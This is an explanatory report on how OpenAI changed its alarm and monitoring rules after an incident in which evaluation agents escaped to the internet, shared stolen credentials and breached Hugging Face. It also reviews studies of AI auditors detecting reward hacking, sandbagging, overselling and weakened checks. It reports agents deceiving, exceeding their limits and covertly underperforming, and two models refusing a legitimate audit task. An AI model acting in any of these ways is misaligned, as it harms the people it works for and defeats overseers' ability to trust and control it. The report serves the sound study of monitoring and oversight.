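OpenAI announced new rules for alarms in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026 and added details in the technical report eight days later. When a monitor finds concerning activity, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alarms, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is a false positive.

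OpenAI is also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time.

Together these rules reverse the default. On 27 June the run continued because nobody decided that it had to stop. Under the new rule, a run with an unresolved severe alarm stops unless someone shows that it is safe to continue. The change affects the outcome only when staff are unsure, run out of time or don't look.

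Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs, as does whether to check an alarm at all. If a needless pause costs $10,000 and a timely one prevents $1 million of harm, staff should pause whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 1%. Demanding conclusive proof that an alarm is false makes sense at those stakes, but much less sense when the alarm is about an agent that edited the wrong file. OpenAI applies the rule only to its most severe alarms.

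The rule might not have stopped the run on 27 June. Staff correctly attributed that alarm to a hacking evaluation. If they had counted it as a false positive, they could have cleared it well within 30 minutes and let the run continue. The rule would have helped only if staff also had to show that the agents were staying within the limits of the test. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents. The list would make it harder to dismiss an alarm in this way.

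The rule would probably have made more difference on 19 July. If staff had received the alarm at 12:03 and failed to clear it, they would have paused the runs by 12:33. Even if the notification had taken 30 minutes to arrive, they would have paused them by 13:03, well before agents began reading the stored secrets. This assumes that staff answered promptly on a Sunday morning and that OpenAI classed the alarm as one of the most severe. OpenAI announced the rule for its new monitors, but a separate security tool raised this alarm.

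A process that takes up to an hour can also be too slow. On 11 July, agents first obtained credentials from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 and shared them with other agents at 05:04, 26 minutes later. If the first alarm had come at 04:38, the process could not have stopped the sharing. An alarm when the agents regained internet access, about three days earlier, would have left plenty of time. Similarly, barriers at a guarded site help responders only when they delay an intruder who has already been detected.

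### The cost of false positives under the new rule

Reversing the default makes false positives more disruptive. Suppose a company gets 20 severe alarms a week and only one is real. Staff clear 12 of the 19 false ones within 30 minutes, and the other seven cause needless pauses. If each pause lasts six hours, the company loses 42 hours of running time a week. If one person from each of three teams spends half an hour on every alarm, the alarms also take up 30 hours of staff time a week, some of it at night.

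The old default would have let all seven harmless runs continue while staff investigated, but it might also have let the harmful one continue. If two alarms arrive at once and staff can investigate only one, the old default lets the other run continue unexamined, while the new default pauses it. Under the new default, a shortage of reviewers therefore leads to lost work instead of missed intrusions, which makes the shortage much easier for managers to notice.

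It also gives people a reason to clear alarms too readily. A researcher whose experiment has been stopped will want to restart it, and a reviewer who has seen 19 false alarms out of 20 may start to accept weak evidence as conclusive. Alarm fatigue would then lead to hasty clearances instead of unanswered alarms. OpenAI did not define "conclusively" in its August posts, so it is hard to judge how well the rule guards against this.

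Automatic termination has a similar drawback. If staff missed one page in 20, the 19 false alarms in the example would end about one harmless run a week. Termination is also more disruptive than a pause, because the company may have to restart the work from the beginning. But a real alarm would stop the run even if the person paged was asleep.

False alarms do less harm when pauses are short and reversible. In a 20 July post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI described a monitor that pauses a session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm is false. A needless pause in one person's session may waste only a few minutes. That is more time than a wrong block in Claude Code wastes, but far less than halting an evaluation for six hours. The drawback is that the user who clears the alarm also wants the work finished.

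### From paging people to stopping work automatically

By November, OpenAI could stop a run much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the remaining delay comes from stored permissions, which take time to expire, and OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

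Those 35 seconds begin only once a person or a system has decided to stop the run. On 19 July most of the delay came before that decision, so a faster switch alone would have saved little time. Automating the decision saves more, and according to 凤凰网, OpenAI's monitors can now either raise an alarm or pause a task themselves, depending on the risk.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI trains its models in environments with no internet connection, and that work now stops automatically, without waiting for a reviewer, if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

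It makes sense to automate this alarm. Before the incident, some research tasks were allowed to use the internet, so a connection could easily be harmless. In an environment with no internet access, a connection almost always means something has gone wrong. OpenAI has in effect removed a source of nuisance alarms, as a nuclear site does when it clears plants from its detection zone. An alarm about a model's intentions is much harder to automate, because an agent in a hacking test has legitimate reasons to think about attacks.

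If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system also refuses all requests from the models Control Room covers until it is working again. An agent therefore gains nothing by disabling it, but an ordinary technical fault can halt a large amount of research.

### How many alarms reach a person

OpenAI now monitors far more activity than it did in July. In August, it required monitoring of all training and evaluations involving tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. For Astra, a newer and more capable model, it required monitoring of all tool use. By November, the requirement covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

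If every suspicious step went straight to a person, wider coverage would flood reviewers with alarms. OpenAI instead passes possible alarms through four automated stages, numbered zero to three in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first stage uses activation probes, which are detectors that need little compute and inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. Suspicious cases then go to a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation before people respond.

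OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. Monitoring would presumably use much more without the first stage, which takes little computing power, because the later stages would have to examine everything.

These stages could greatly reduce human work. Suppose agents take a million harmless steps a day, and the probes flag 1% of them, or 10,000. If each of the next three stages dismisses 90% of what it receives, staff would see ten false positives a day. That is a rate of 1 in 100,000, about what Axelsson wanted for his small computer network.

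The stages can also discard real alarms. If each of the four passes on 95% of the harmful steps it receives, only about 81% will reach a person. These figures are invented, and as with paired sensors, the result would change if the stages tended to make the same mistakes. OpenAI's August posts didn't say how many alarms there were or how many hours people spent reviewing them, so readers can't check whether severe alarms were rare enough for people to spend 30 minutes carefully reviewing each one.

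### Would the new monitor have caught the agents?

OpenAI tested its current monitor on records of the incident. The company says that if the monitor had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The test is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI also wrote that it had used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitor's recall (detection probability) on the types of behaviour seen in the incident. If the present monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same incident it had used to improve it. Such results can be far too optimistic. Canale's network detector, for example, did much worse on types of attack that had not been used to tune it.

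OpenAI also published no false positive rate for the test. Agents in ExploitGym look for ways to attack software, so a monitor that paged staff about every run would have caught the incident too. Judging the monitor requires knowing how often it raises a severe alarm on runs in which agents attack only their assigned targets.

Even an early page might not have led staff to pause the run. They had traced the 27 June alarm to its source and let the run continue, and they might have done the same in July. To conclude from OpenAI's claim about the monitor that the break-in would have been prevented, one must also assume that staff would have applied the new rule strictly.

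The phrase "more than a day" is cautious in one respect. The agents had regained internet access about three days before they first extracted information from Hugging Face's systems, so the monitor could have missed the first signs and still given staff more than a day's warning. Staff would have needed only an hour or so to assess the alarm and pause the runs.

There are also good reasons to think a monitor would have noticed something. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that their actions were probably unauthorised. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also ran auto-review, a separate model that checks actions in its coding product Codex, on some records of the incident. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This result is more persuasive than the test of the improved monitor because auto-review had not been designed around this incident, though it also lacks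 a false positive rate.

The biggest improvement is probably that OpenAI now runs monitors on these evaluations. In July it had not switched them on there, so they had no chance of detecting anything. Even a mediocre monitor would have had some chance of catching agents that described their plans so plainly.

Later incidents may be harder to detect. OpenAI's October account lists tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, attempts by testers to beat the monitor, and audits of current activity. The last three could reveal weaknesses that a replay of July's records would miss. One such weakness could come from changes in the models, since Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Astra appears to write out less of its reasoning than earlier models. The monitor also examines actions and internal activity, but its success on agents that wrote out their reasoning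 freely is weak evidence of how it will perform on a model that writes out less.

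## AI models that audit the records of other AI agents

After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators had to work out what more than a thousand agents had done over several days. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked on this at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had other AI agents read most of the records.

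An AI model that audits finished records has much the same job as a live monitor, because it has to pick out the few records worth a person's attention.

### More records than people can read

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many were several million tokens (words or pieces of words) long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Even if the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens, one person reading full time would have needed more than 30 years to read them all. The agents had also posted more than 70,000 messages and files to their main message board, split across 1.2 million entries.

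The investigators therefore used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed sub-agents. This cost about $400,000 in model use, or roughly $300 per transcript, excluding the message board. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow, so the investigators could check only part of it.

METR warned that it had relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

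GPT-5.6 Sol's analyses also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, its review suggested that the first analysis might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

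About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. The investigators did not catch it lying in that analysis but were not confident they would have noticed.

METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. So the realistic alternative to using an unreliable AI reader was to leave most of the records unread.

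The investigators could not calculate how often their AI readers were wrong, because nobody knew the right answers. Measuring the error rate requires records that people have already labelled.

### Testing auditors on labelled records

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested five models on the records of other AI agents. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano had been in an earlier METR test, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were newer. The models looked for reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms.

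The records came from METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. METR searched for odd scores and suspicious keywords, used models to sort transcripts, and found 103 reward hacks that nobody had prompted. A person then reviewed each hack. Reviewers also confirmed that 1,014 other runs were harmless.

Natural sandbagging was much harder to find, and METR had no examples of its most serious forms. METR instead told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model remove any mention of those instructions from Claude's reasoning.

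With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary, reports consistent figures of 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

In METR's test a year earlier, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacks and 78% of sandbagging at the same false positive rate. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor, so a newer model cannot explain the rise from 87% to 98%. A different selection of runs might explain it, since METR keeps part of the collection private. The sample is also small. Even if Hall and Thompson used all 103 reward hacks, 98% would mean catching about 101 of them, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 93%.

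The sandbagging result is less informative about real agents, because a model told to sabotage its work often does so obviously. METR expects some real sandbagging to be impossible to detect from a transcript. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed one model's covert underperformance on safety research, so a lack of alarms is weak evidence that an agent did its best.

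The 5% false positive rate came from METR's estimate of how many alarms its researchers could review during an evaluation. That rate would be far too high for a company with a million harmless sessions a day, because it would produce 50,000 false positives daily. METR's collection is also too small to show that an auditor's false positive rate is low enough for such a company. An auditor that flagged none of the 1,014 harmless runs could still have an actual false positive rate of 0.3%, which would give the company 3,000 false positives a day.

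OpenTools puts the result at 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That is a precision of 40%, not far below the 53% precision of the alerts that air traffic controllers kept responding to. The number of alarms may be the bigger problem. A reviewer who takes ten minutes on each alarm would need more than 800 hours to check all 5,000.

Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested do not seem practical where catching nearly every case of bad behaviour is very important, because trying to catch more cases produced more false alarms. They thought the models could be extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is.

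Hall and Thompson also tried two other Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to audit the records. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but they had kept METR's so that the results would be comparable.

### How often agents seriously misbehave

The 40% precision can't apply everywhere, because precision depends on the base rate, as Axelsson showed for computer networks. METR's collection is no basis for estimating how common bad behaviour is, since METR went looking for it and created much of it.

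*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from staff at Transluce, the AI research organisation that ran the study. An AI judge searched the sessions for overselling, such as telling the user that tests had passed when the agent never ran them, and for weakening a review or check of the agent's work without permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

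| Severe behaviour | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Weakening a check | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The two groups differ so much that a single base rate for coding agents would be misleading. The users, tasks and models may all have differed, which is why Zhang warns against comparing models.

An auditor with an 80% detection probability and a 5% false positive rate would have very different precision in the two settings. For every 10,000 sessions, it would raise:

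| Share of sessions with misbehaviour | Real alarms | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 320 | 480 | 40% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% |

The 4% row has the same ratio of false to real alarms as the news summary. At the rate Zhang found for either behaviour in public sessions, three alarms in four would be false. At the rate of overselling in Transluce's own sessions, almost all of them would be. (These behaviours are not the ones Hall and Thompson tested, so the calculation is only an illustration.)

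Zhang's team used Claude Opus 5 as the judge. It was one of the models that had refused Hall and Thompson's task, so its use here supports their guess that the prompt caused the refusals. To check the judge, the team ran it on 100 random sessions, read cases it had rated severe, and rewrote its instructions where they disagreed with its ratings. They also compared its results with a small set of sessions labelled by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed every severe case, writing the best argument that the behaviour had not occurred before deciding whether to overturn the judgement. The team read the cases where the two models disagreed and revised the instructions again.

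These checks protect fairly well against false positives. They are little help in estimating how many cases the judge missed, because the sceptic examined only cases the judge had already flagged, and a random sample of 100 public sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each behaviour.

Even a few false positives could matter at such low rates. Suppose severe overselling occurs in 1% of sessions, and the judge catches 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. The judge would report a rate of 1.9%, nearly double the true one.

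The same problem limits what Hall and Thompson's auditors can reveal about how common bad behaviour is. An auditor with a 5% false positive rate will flag 5% of sessions even if every agent behaves perfectly. Researchers can correct for this if they know the auditor's false positive rate *f* and detection probability *d*:

true rate = (share of sessions flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If an auditor flags 6.5% of sessions, with a false positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, the true rate of misbehaviour is 2%. But if the false positive rate is really 6%, the true rate is only 0.7%. An error of one percentage point therefore makes the estimate almost three times too high. Unless their false positive rate is known precisely for the same kind of sessions, such auditors are better at finding examples of rare misbehaviour than at measuring how common it is.

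False positive rates vary widely between models. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same instructions for detecting reward hacking and flagged any response that a model scored above 50 out of 100. The false positive rate ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. A company that switched to a cheaper auditor without adjusting the threshold could get 16 times as many false positives.

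The four strongest models that Quan and colleagues could compare were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on records of agents working in many steps than on other text. The datasets differed in several other ways, so the number of steps may not be the cause. Still, a good average score on short answers is a poor guide to how well a model will do on long agent records.

Adjusting the threshold may not help much either. METR asked its monitors for a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and found that many rarely gave a score between the extremes. If almost every transcript scores either 0 or 10, thresholds of 3 and 8 will flag nearly the same transcripts.

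### Honest failure as wind and animals

A monitor for reward hacking often looks for an agent whose apparent success exceeds its real progress. Honest mistakes can produce the same gap, because an agent that wrongly believes it has finished may look much like one that cheated. An alarm about the honest agent is like a nuisance alarm set off by the wind or an animal. Agents fail honestly far more often than they cheat, just as more animals than intruders cross a perimeter.

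The comparison is imperfect because a fox at the fence needs no response, while a user probably wants to know that a task has failed. But the user needs to fix the work, and an alarm about cheating may lead to an investigation of the agent instead.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested whether monitors could distinguish hacking from failure. An agent running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had to match four orders with their delivery records. It could see its score, the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by taking unfinished orders off the list or by marking them complete without the right records.

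The labels came from software that replayed every action, checked whether the agent had used either shortcut, and recalculated the score without it, so they did not depend on anyone's opinion. In one scripted example, three agents all scored 100% after completing only half the work correctly. One had entered some wrong quantities and left out some evidence, while the other two had each used a shortcut. Only the recalculated score distinguished the honest agent, whose score stayed at 100%, from the two that cheated.

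The main test had 60 runs. The agent tried to cheat in 14, failed honestly in 35 and succeeded honestly in nine. (Kezendirane excluded the other two.) Three models then acted as monitors. The narrow prompt defined cheating as only the two known shortcuts, while the broad prompt also included anything else that raised the score without real progress.

| Monitor | Prompt | Cheating caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
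|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Narrow | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3B | Broad | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B | Narrow | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 8B | Broad | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Narrow | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Broad | 9 | 1 |

Changing Llama 8B's prompt had much the same effect as moving a detection threshold. The model caught nearly all the cheating but flagged more than half the honest failures with one prompt, and flagged no honest failures but missed most of the cheating with another. Gemini, which was much better at the task itself, had a better trade-off. With the broad prompt, it flagged one honest failure and caught more than twice as much cheating as Llama 8B did with no false positives.

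For the results in the table, the monitors also received a summary of what each action had changed. The summary did not help the small monitor, Llama 8B, which flagged 20 honest failures under the narrow prompt with it and 10 without it. A similar summary greatly improved the approval system for coding agents described earlier, so the benefit may depend on whether the monitor is capable enough to use it.

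A larger follow-up suggests that many of Llama 8B's false positives had little to do with inflated scores. Under the narrow prompt, the model flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. Almost all the failures in that study had scores below the agent's real progress. In physical security terms, these false positives are closer to false alarms from faulty equipment than to nuisance alarms, and the obvious fix is a better monitor.

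A monitor can also raise a correct alarm but explain it wrongly. In 30 scripted runs, an agent cheated in a way that neither prompt named. Gemini usually described the agent's actions accurately but flagged none of the runs. Llama 8B flagged all 30 when it had the full record and the narrow prompt, but its explanations cited things the agent had not done. A reviewer who checked such an explanation would find it false and might dismiss a real alarm.

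These results come from one artificial task, one small agent in the main test and only one relatively capable monitor. With 14 attempts at cheating, Gemini's true detection probability under the broad prompt could be anywhere from 39% to 84%. About a quarter of the runs involved cheating, far more than Zhang found in real sessions. Nine of Gemini's ten alarms were correct, a precision of 90%, but precision would fall to about 37% if only 2% of runs involved cheating and its error rates stayed the same. Its one false positive in 44 honest runs is also compatible with a true false positive rate of 12%, which would lower that 37% to about 10%.

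A simple program with two rules did better than any of the models, catching all 14 attempts and flagging one honest failure. It had an advantage, because its rules were the same definitions that produced the labels. It missed all 30 scripted runs with the other kind of cheating.

Zhang's team addressed honest failure in its definition of a severe case. The full instructions, in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, tell the judge to disregard incompetence. An agent that misreads a test result and reports success has made a mistake, but the judge should treat a result reported with no evidence at all as fabrication. The distinction is sensible, but a person and a model could easily disagree about how much evidence an agent needed for its false claim to count as a mistake.

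### When reviewers disagree about the label

To count false positives, someone has to decide which events were harmless. This is usually easy for a fence alarm once the operator has a clear picture of what triggered it, but careful people can read an AI agent's whole record and still disagree about whether what it did was harmless.

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 transcripts. They agree that 930 are harmless and 20 contain misconduct, but they can't agree about the other 50. An auditor flags 20 of the harmless transcripts, 18 with clear misconduct and 30 of the disputed ones. Its results depend heavily on how the reviewers classify the disputed transcripts:

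| Measure | Disputed cases count as harmless | Disputed cases count as misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| Detection probability | 90% | 69% |
| Precision | 26% | 71% |

The auditor flagged the same 68 transcripts in both columns. A company could report fewer false positives by choosing the broader definition of misconduct, or fewer misses by choosing the narrower one, without improving the auditor.

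The studies in this section made several such choices. METR labelled a run as misbehaviour if the agent tried to misbehave, even if it failed, and acknowledged that some labels were open to interpretation. Zhang's judge assessed each session at its worst moment, so an agent that falsely claimed success counted as overselling even if it corrected itself a few messages later. A reviewer who cared only about the final result might call that label a false positive.

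Quan and colleagues combined datasets with different labelling rules. In one of their examples of reward hacking, a model scored partly on positive words adds needless superlatives to a recommendation letter. People would disagree about whether that is cheating or normal for a recommendation letter.

Zhang's team showed some of this uncertainty by having the judge mark a case as a "tough call" when the arguments on each side were about equally strong. In one example, an agent added a link to a website's menu and put the new version online. It then listed the link as "verified working", although it could not see the page without logging in. The team classed this as overselling that was not severe, and as a tough call.

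Labels can also be wrong. METR estimates that 6% of the 8,229 transcripts it presumed harmless but did not fully review, or about 490, are mislabelled. If all of these contain misbehaviour, a perfect auditor would flag every one and appear to have a false positive rate of 6%, higher than the 5% at which METR compared its monitors. METR avoided this problem by testing its monitors only on transcripts that people had reviewed.
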